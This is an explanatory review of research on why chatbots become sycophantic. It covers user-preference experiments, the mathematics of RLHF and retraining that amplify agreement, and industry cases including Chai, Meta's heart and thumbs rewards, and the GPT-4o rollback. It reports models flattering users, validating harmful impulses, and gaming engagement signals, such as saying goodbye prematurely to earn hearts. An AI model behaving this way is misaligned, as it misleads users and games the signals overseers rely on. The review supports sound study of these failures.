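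Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further the way they were leaning. Instead, the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it raised points they had missed as well as agreeing with them. With the more sycophantic chatbot, choices ended up about where they would have been with no chatbot.

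The two teams compared different levels of agreement, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Cheng and colleagues. In the live chats about real quarrels, the agreeing chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the alternative disapproved. In the decision tasks, the ordinary chatbot was about as agreeable as the average commercial model, and the alternative was much more agreeable. Together, the experiments suggest that people prefer the usual amount of agreement to either disapproval or extra agreement. Hall and Hart's finding that people liked an ordinary chatbot about as much as a validating one fits this reading.

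Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. If so, user signals would give developers little reason to make an ordinary chatbot more flattering, but would discourage them from making it much blunter. The bliss point may also vary by subject. Someone describing a row with their sister may want much more support than someone pricing a lottery ticket, because few people take pride in how they price one. Neither team tested the full range of agreement on a single subject, so this is still a guess.

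People can also object to compliments while enjoying agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann cite Sun and Wang (2026), who found that agreement raised trust when it came without flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. A developer who responds to complaints about flattery could therefore remove the compliments and leave the one-sided advice in place.

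Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is also the best evidence here on tasks where mistakes have consequences. Before most decisions, participants could say whether they would rather have a chatbot for this task than for a later one. They tended to ask for it on tasks where people found it useful and enjoyable, and showed no sign of seeking it out on tasks where it would push them further towards their first leaning. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings more than others did. But the stakes were mostly a few dollars, and nobody's health or job depended on the answer.

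### When the chatbot disagrees about a diagnosis

A medical experiment from November 2026 shows that people often accept an AI recommendation that contradicts their own choice. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues gave 81 people eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, each with three possible diagnoses. Participants chose a diagnosis, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recorded AI recommendation, and then chose again. By design, the recommendation agreed with them in four cases and contradicted them in the other four, whatever they had first chosen.

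| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

It made no measurable difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical.

The researchers attribute the results to two biases, deference to the AI and confirmation bias. They infer that deference played a large part because so many people switched. But if people were only deferring, the researchers argue, the AI's disagreement should have lowered their confidence about as much as its agreement raised it. It didn't, which they take as a sign of confirmation bias.

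That second argument is weaker than it looks, because somebody who switches is then rating a different diagnosis. Take a person who gives their first choice a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. They think the AI is right 70% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the two wrong options. If the AI agrees with them, the chance that they were right becomes

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15) ≈ 82%

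If the AI names one of the other two diagnoses, the probability of that diagnosis rises to about 61% and the probability of the person's original diagnosis falls to 26%. The person should switch to the new diagnosis and be slightly surer of it than they were of the original. So a perfectly unbiased person would become much more confident when the AI agreed with them and no less confident when it disagreed.

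People who switched diagnoses in the experiment also ended up more confident than before, by 0.24 points. The better evidence for confirmation bias comes from those who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it. Their confidence fell by only 0.36 points, much less than agreement usually raised it. But they may simply have been the people who trusted the AI least.

The participants were mostly under 35, many were acquaintances of the researchers, and the symptoms weren't their own. A person frightened about a lump might be more reluctant to give up a harmless explanation, or might give it up sooner. The experiment also didn't measure which recommendations people liked. Still, it provides some evidence against the idea that users reject whatever contradicts them, since participants chose the AI's judgment over their own in nearly half the cases.

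### From a rating to a click

These experiments measured ratings, stated wishes and choices between chatbots. Regenerating an answer or picking between side-by-side answers is a different act, so the preference for agreement could be stronger or weaker.

Cheng and colleagues' participants each rated one kind of reply without seeing the alternative, but someone picking between two answers sees both. If one answer says that antibiotics don't work on viruses, it may alert the user to the mistake in the other, making the agreeable answer less appealing than it would have been alone. When the question is about the user's own behaviour, there may be no such fact to notice, and criticism might seem harsher next to a reply that takes the user's side.

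The experimental chatbots also differed far more than two answers from one product usually do, because the researchers designed one to endorse people and the other to disapprove. Two ordinary replies to the same prompt will often both agree with the user or both disagree, and then the user chooses based on length or layout. In the arena votes, too, one answer rarely went along with a user's mistake more than the other did.

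Regenerations are even harder to predict from ratings. Wanting to return to an agreeable chatbot next week is different from wanting a second answer now. In the self-diagnosis experiment, many people whom the AI contradicted adopted its answer within seconds, so they would have had little reason to ask for another.

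## How selection can turn a small preference into a habit of agreeing

Most preferences for agreement that researchers have measured are small. Repeated training can magnify them because each round applies the preference to a model that earlier rounds have already shifted toward agreement.

Suppose users believe that antibiotics cure colds, and 30% of a chatbot's answers agree with them while 70% correct them. Users keep 90% of the agreeing answers and 60% of the corrections. When they reject an answer, they regenerate it and get a new one from the same mix. These numbers are invented because no company has published such rates.

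Out of 1,000 first answers, 300 agree with the user, and users keep 270 of them. The other 700 are corrections, and users keep 420. So 270 of the 690 kept answers, or 39%, agree. Users who regenerate get the same mix of answers and keep each kind at the same rate, so the answers they eventually keep also agree 39% of the time.

Suppose the developer trains the next version to imitate the kept answers, and it does so perfectly. Users treat the new version as they treated the old one, and the developer retrains again. The last column shows what happens if users have the opposite habits.

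| Rounds of retraining | Agreement if users keep 90% of agreeing answers and 60% of corrections | Agreement if users keep 60% of agreeing answers and 90% of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% |
| 4 | 68% | 8% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |

In the middle column, each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 90/60, or 1.5. Those users keep most corrections, but the chatbot still ends up supporting the false belief about three times in four. If users kept agreeing answers and corrections equally often, agreement would stay at 30% however many answers they regenerated.

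### From choices to scores

Developers who train a reward model take a longer route to a similar result. The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a hidden strength, and an answer's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. An answer with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times in four. Reward models work with the natural logarithm of the strength, called the score or reward, r:

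P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher is chosen about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this "a useful approximation of human preferences".

Even a perfect reward model can distort a chatbot's behaviour if the chatbot is trained only to maximise the model's score. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a prompt with two possible answers, one of which 51% of people prefer. The preferred answer scores only 0.04 higher, but a chatbot trained purely for the highest average score would give that answer every time.

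Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They maximise

average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. A larger β means a weaker penalty and so a harder push towards high scores. (Xiao and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse.) The best possible mix of answers is then

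new share of an answer ∝ starting share × e^(β × score)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". If the chatbot starts out giving the two answers equally often, the one that 51% of people prefer gets a 51% share with β at 1, 60% with β at 10 and 98% with β at 100.

The penalty also preserves the starting model's habits, including bad ones. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 95% of the time, and people prefer the correction three times in four. With β at 1, the trained chatbot still agrees 86% of the time. In the extreme case, if the starting model never gives an answer, the trained chatbot never will either, no matter how many people would like it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

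Retraining on chosen answers has much the same effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies models retrained on the outputs users pick. Its example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures and lets the user enlarge a favourite, which may then enter a training dataset. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if users pick from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of retraining are equivalent to reward maximisation with β equal to t.

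With only two candidates, each round raises agreement by less. If agreeing answers win 60% of side-by-side picks against corrections, retraining on the picked answers raises agreement from 30% to 34% after one round and to about 53% after five.

Selection can also favour a trait that nobody was selecting for. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on its own pictures, keeping 2,500 out of 50,000 in each round and favouring those that a separate classifier could label most confidently. The classifier was more confident about some types of picture than others, so the mix of types became steadily more uneven, even though type wasn't part of the selection rule. A preference for warm or confident answers could increase agreement in the same way, even if users didn't particularly want the chatbot to agree.

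### When agreement rises

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when reward maximisation makes a chatbot more agreeable. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for a given prompt,

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

Both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive, and agreement rises, exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average e^(βr) than corrections do.

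An answer's weight is e^(βr). If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average weights of agreeing answers and corrections. In the antibiotics example, corrections can have a weight of 1 and agreeing answers 1.5. The covariance is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, and the average weight is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives about 0.09, the rise from 30% to 39%.

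The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the chatbot nearly always gives the same kind of answer. A chatbot that agrees 1% of the time would agree only 1.5% of the time after one round. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification practically disappears when a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. That is right for one round of gentle training, but repeated rounds multiply the odds of agreeing by 1.5 each time. If users' habits never changed, this chatbot would agree more than half the time after the twelfth round.

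When β is small, only the average scores matter, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. When β is large, the few highest-scoring answers can outweigh the rest. In a case adapted from the paper, every agreeing answer scores 1, 95% of corrections score 0, and the other 5%, which are exceptionally well explained, score 3. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 37% with β at 1 but falls to 13% with β at 2, which trains harder on the same scores.

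A developer can also use the reward model without retraining the chatbot, by drawing N answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N selection, only the ranking of the answers matters. If U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer,

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

If every agreeing answer outranks every correction, a correction is selected from four draws only when all four are corrections, so the chatbot agrees 76% of the time. If every correction outranks every agreeing answer, it agrees less than 1% of the time. In practice, the two groups' scores overlap, so the effect is usually smaller. A tendency to rank corrections higher presumably explains why best-of-N selection reduced two kinds of sycophancy in Sharma and colleagues' test.

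### How biased choices create the gap in scores

A reward model can learn to score agreeing answers above corrections, or the reverse, only from comparisons that pair one with the other. Shapira and colleagues average, over all such pairs, the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the mean score of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. When the average is positive, light training increases agreement.

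Counting wins can give a different answer from comparing mean scores, because log-odds give extra weight to answers that almost always lose. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so silly that it wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of the comparisons. But its mean score is 0.09 lower, so light training would slightly reduce agreement. So a finding that people usually pick the agreeing answer, like the one from the arena votes, is good evidence of a preference for agreement, but it doesn't show whether training will increase or reduce it.

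The link is also weaker when people's choices don't fit the model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the fitted scores favour correction by 0.07. They prove that this reversal can't happen if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors on mixed pairs.

Regenerations and picks might produce a larger bias than hired raters do, because users may themselves hold the mistaken belief behind their question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, but they did not test this. The conjecture fits the contrast Findeis and colleagues found between arena visitors and recruited annotators, but those groups also saw different prompts.

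### Why the data format matters

A developer could train on pairs of answers instead of only on kept answers, matching each answer that a user replaced with the one the user kept. In the antibiotics example, 10,000 conversations would produce 2,139 pairs in which the user replaced the first answer and kept the second. Most pairs contain two corrections or two agreeing answers, so they provide no information about agreement. In 756 pairs, the user replaced a correction and kept an agreeing answer, and in 126 the user did the opposite, so the pairs with one answer of each kind favor agreement 6 to 1.

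The same users' kept answers favoured agreement by a factor of only 1.5, because users keep 90% of agreeing answers and 60% of corrections. Pairs also depend on how often users replace each kind of answer. Users replace 40% of corrections and 10% of agreeing answers, a factor of 4, so the pairs favour agreement by a factor of 1.5 × 4 = 6.

A reward model fitted to these pairs would score agreeing answers about 1.8 points higher. With β at 1, one round of training would raise the chatbot's agreement rate from 30% to 72%, compared with 39% for one round of retraining on kept answers. With β at 2, the rate would reach 94%. If the rates at which users keep agreeing answers and corrections were swapped, corrections would be preferred 6 to 1, and training with β at 1 would reduce the agreement rate to 7%.

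Accidental regenerations also affect the two formats differently. If server errors made users replace a tenth of the answers they would otherwise have kept, the keeping rates would fall to 81% and 54%. Their ratio would stay at 1.5, so 39% of kept answers would still agree. But the ratio in the mixed pairs would fall from 6 to about 3.6, because the replaced answers would include many that users had no objection to.

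### Testing the theory on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a mistaken suggestion to factual questions. For example, they followed a question about whether muscle can turn into fat with "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer with "Are you sure?"

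For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in half and to be accurate in the other half. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges, and it was similar across the reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

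So these reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. Training could still make a chatbot more sycophantic on many others, but an average over all prompts might show little change or even an improvement.

To test the prediction about direction, the researchers split the prompts by whether agreeing answers had scored higher, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. They also found that a public model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. The best-of-N result is better evidence for the theory because that test used the reward model whose scores they had measured.

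The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user probably produced more encouraging and less hedged answers, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts also don't involve a factual mistake. One example in the paper asks the chatbot for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

### How well the assumptions hold

The example assumes that each regenerated answer is an independent draw with a 30% chance of agreeing, but real answers to the same prompt are often similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 answers per prompt from each of 42 models and found that a model's answers stayed fairly similar even when the prompt was reworded. In the extreme case, a chatbot that agrees 30% of the time on average might always agree on 30 prompts in 100 and never on the other 70. No user would see both kinds of answer to one prompt,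 so the 6-to-1 pairs would not exist. Training on kept answers could still include too many of the agreeable conversations, but the theorem doesn't cover how a chatbot would generalise from those to other prompts.

People's habits may change as they get used to a chatbot. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. If the developer trains only on outputs that users choose, one kind of output can take over completely, and users come to prefer it. The proof guarantees this only when that output already has more than half the share and users' tastes are close to it.

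Mixing in enough fixed reference data leads to a single stable outcome, wherever the model and its users start. Even if users never change, agreement in the antibiotics example levels off at 40% instead of climbing towards 100% when half the training data always comes from the original mix.

Users might also start replacing agreeable answers once there are too many of them, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated an extra-agreeable chatbot lower than an ordinary one. That would slow or stop the rise in agreement, but Wei and colleagues' model doesn't include this possibility.

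The developer may also misread what users want. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines training data chosen by people whose aims differ from ordinary users' preferences. Retraining on this data still moves outputs toward what users prefer if those aims and preferences are positively correlated, but may not if the correlation is negative. A developer who treats every regeneration as a complaint similarly relies on regenerations being positively correlated with dissatisfaction.

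A standard reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. If two political camps each pick answers that suit them and nobody states a view in the prompt, their choices can cancel out. But if users state their views, the reward model can learn to favour answers that agree with whichever view the user states.

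Preferences may not fit a single scale. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people can prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, in which A might beat B on warmth but lose to C on accuracy.

The theory also needs the reward model to score agreeing answers differently from corrections. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found sycophancy in five high-quality reward models. Removing simple patterns from a reward model's internal activity reduced biases about length, hedging and answer position, but this method did not work well on sycophancy.

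Limiting the qualities a reward model can use to score answers helps, but it doesn't rule out rewarding sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model that scores answers on a list of named qualities, and argues that such a model has less capacity to learn a bias that isn't on the list. But sycophancy was on the list, and the model learned to reward it even though it was trained on the preferences of an AI guided by principles that discourage sycophancy.

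A reward model may encourage agreement without detecting it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a chatbot trained to exploit only a reward model's preference for longer answers also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. A preference for confidence could have a similar effect. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of uncertainty to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at choosing them fell by an average of 22.6%. A correction may therefore lose to a confident endorsement partly because it is worded cautiously.

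### Agreement that predates preference training

The main evidence against blaming preferences comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The table shows sycophancy scores before and after preference training (higher is worse).

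| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validating the user when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came later, during OLMo 3's reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, when its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

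These results are consistent with the theorem, which predicts a rise only if agreeing answers get higher scores. They show that preference training doesn't automatically make a chatbot more agreeable, and that a developer can't assume the starting model is neutral. The datasets were the model developers' own training sets, not logs of users regenerating answers.

Yang and colleagues scored the answers in those datasets using a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to sycophancy. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. But texts with cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad" also tended to score high, so the measure may partly reflect tone.

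Human preferences could also have influenced the earlier stage indirectly. Many of the example answers came from leading companies' models that had already been through preference training, so these small models may have learned some of their agreeableness. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a separate collection of human preferences, which scored lower than both the example answers and the preference data.

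## What happened when models were trained on user signals

The small open models that Yang and colleagues tested were trained on datasets put together by the models' developers. Companies with popular chatbots can also train on what their own users do, and a few have published results. These companies mostly report whether people reacted, kept talking or came back the next month, and seldom whether the answers were true.

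### Regenerations at Chai

Chai's app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company used regenerations to choose the chatbots' replies. They labelled a reply 0 if the user had regenerated it at least once and 1 otherwise, assuming that users were satisfied with replies they didn't regenerate. They then trained a reward model, about a fiftieth the size of the chatbot, to predict the label from the recent conversation. At each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest.

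This is best-of-N selection with N = 4. The chatbot never changed, so a bias in users' habits could affect which reply they saw but couldn't build up over rounds of retraining. Chai planned to use its latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

Chai Research had plenty of labels from its users. In a blog post, the company reported that its app produced more than 70 million replies a day and that users regenerated around 20% of them. Users rewrote another 3%, which the company took as a sign that they had already regenerated several times and were fed up.

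In the main test, Irvine and colleagues followed four groups of new users for thirty days. One group had no reward model. The other three had reward models that predicted different things, and the table compares each of them with the first group.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regenerations | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
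| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

With the reward model trained on regenerations, about 25% more people were still using the app on day 30 than would have been otherwise. But regenerations fell by only 7.9%, which would take users who had been regenerating 20% of replies to a little over 18%. The reward model trained on continued conversations reduced regenerations slightly more, yet raised retention only half as much. Something other than fewer regenerations was probably bringing people back, but the researchers don't identify it.

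In shorter tests, the selection worked better when the reward model was trained on more labels. A reward model trained on 1.5 million replies labelled by regeneration lengthened conversations by 8.6%, and one trained on 12 million lengthened them by 20.6%. This suggests that regenerations contain information about what Chai's users like, even though some result from dropped connections or idle curiosity, because more labels wouldn't help if they were pure noise.

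Irvine and colleagues did not measure truth, which hardly matters for much of what people do on Chai. Someone who regenerates a pirate captain's threat wants a better threat, and a captain who agreed with everything would make the story dull. The test shows that a company has used regenerations to decide what users see and has benefited commercially. We can't tell from it whether the same method would favour agreement in a chatbot that people ask about antibiotics.

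Researchers have also begun training models on users' written follow-ups, such as requests to try again with a more direct answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the words the model originally favoured with those it would favour after seeing the user's message. Training then reinforces the words that fit the message and discourages others, such as filler, without a reward model or labels.

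This should help when the user's complaint is fair. If the user writes "But antibiotics worked for me last time", the effect depends on whether the model would still stand by its answer. Claude 1.3, which nearly always backed down when Sharma and colleagues challenged it, would presumably have learned to give users the answer they wanted before they objected.

### Heart reactions in Meta AI

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, on heart reactions. Users leave a heart by holding a finger on a message and choosing the emoji, which they do on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who left them tended to come back. New users whose share of hearted messages on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second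 week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

The researchers read hearted messages and found mostly encouragement, warm endings to conversations, and factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined it with a helpfulness model based on annotators' choices and a safety model. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and gave each of the three resulting chatbots to a random group of users.

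| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase is a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 answers. The true size of the smaller increase could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 19%.

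Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because only differences between scores matter. If the scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, the gap of 0.25 between the original chatbot and the most heavily trained one means that annotators would prefer the original's answer about 56% of the time. At the lower weight, they would prefer it about 52% of the time, a difference few users would notice.

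Users were more likely to notice the tone. The trained chatbots were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. They asked about half as many follow-up questions. The biggest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

A reward model can learn to favor the wrong behavior even when users' reactions are sincere. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation they enjoyed, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The most heavily trained chatbot began ending conversations that weren't over. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the chatbot said goodbye every time.

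The published results contain no score for the chatbots' factual accuracy. Han and colleagues found that the heart reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though some users had left hearts on answers because they believed them. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. If the user with the cold had been talking to one of these chatbots, training on hearts would have favoured an answer much more for being warm than for being correct, though a warm correction could still have been chosen.

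### Why Meta limited the use of thumbs

A different team at Meta works on characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind these characters. Meta released eight of them after the product launched in July 2024, and seven of those eight increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the product and 19.4% in how much active users did with it.

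Most of the reward in training came from annotators' comparisons of how engaging replies were. The researchers also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. Regenerating isn't one of the five, though the researchers list it among the things users do.

Nie and colleagues decided against using these predictors as rewards in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could score well without giving better replies. Users tend to ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the thumbs predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the researchers found that this reproduced the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. In other cases the predictor responded to the kind of conversation, such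 as romantic role-play, or to the user's good mood before the reply.

Meta kept the predictors of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used them only to help rank candidate replies that later versions would be trained to imitate. This can still shift a model towards replies that the predictors score highly, although it gives the model less opportunity to learn to exploit their faults.

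The company pushed too hard with the twelfth version. A reward model based on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one based on internal testers' conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. People used the product on about the same share of days but did 2.9% less with it. The replies were also full of emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. If users lose interest when a chatbot overdoes something, a company that watches engagement has a reason to stop, but it may stop only once the chatbot is as flattering as users will tolerate.

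Training can also increase a behavior without rewarding it. The researchers removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so including emojis couldn't raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply after 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An agreeable tone might spread in the same way, though nobody tested that.

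The company tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics and coding, but the published scores stop at the seventh version, the last one before launch, so they can't show how live user signals affected accuracy. Across all fifteen versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When somebody asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the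 model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. These other behaviours were more worrying than the flattery, which was the part people made fun of.

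The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward in reinforcement learning based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings weren't entirely new to training, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes them as a regular part of how the company teaches its models to apply its principles. OpenAI believes the changes together shifted the balance between rewards and weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

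An invented example shows how that can happen without any reward becoming worse. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, and the thumbs reward scores the agreeing answer 2 points above the correction. With a weight of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on the thumbs reward, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 − 0.4). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher (0.8 − 0.6), and training starts to favor agreement.

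### Tests that users liked

The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among the things it measures in such A/B tests, along with thumbs and patterns of use, but it does not list side-by-side preferences as part of the added reward. If picks contributed to this episode, the documented route is that they helped a finished model get released. That is still a form of selection, since the company chose one that users liked from several models. An A/B test may yield only one bit of information, as the LessWrong essay argued, but here OpenAI used the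 result to help decide which model hundreds of millions of people would use.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the model did too much to prolong conversations and validate people. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against good metrics. The company relied on the metrics and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

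People in the A/B test liked a model that the public mocked within hours, perhaps because the most vocal users aren't typical. People may also enjoy one flattering answer and object only once they see ChatGPT praising everybody, and a rating of a single answer can't record that objection. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants judged whole conversations, and they rated an extra-agreeable chatbot lower than an ordinary one.

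### How much the thumbs explain

OpenAI explained the shift cautiously. It called its explanation an "early assessment", said each change "may have played a part", and judged that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift because feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a firmer account. They said OpenAI's teams had examined what went into HH and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

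A better test would be to train the same update with and without the thumbs reward and compare the two, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports doing this. Some of the sycophancy also predated HH. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included that one. Thumbs may have contributed to the March version's sycophancy too, but how it was trained isn't public.

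This is good evidence that a major developer trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that the resulting model was unusually sycophantic. It is moderately good evidence that the training caused some of the sycophancy. It provides very little evidence about regenerations. Results from the offline tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good, but a model can answer test questions correctly and still tell a user that a bad idea is brilliant.

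OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination and personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, invite volunteers to try some models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. Its first post had also promised to revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would still train models on what users like, but over a longer period. A user who takes antibiotics for a cold and recovers a week later, for example, may be very satisfied even though the antibiotics didn't help.

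The commercial pressure continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

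### Training on simulated thumbs

Researchers outside a company can't easily rerun an update like GPT-4o's, but they can simulate users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), the year before OpenAI's rollback. They had language models play users who talked to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and rated its replies. They then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those with especially high ratings and fewer like those with especially low ratings, and collected new conversations with the adjusted chatbot.

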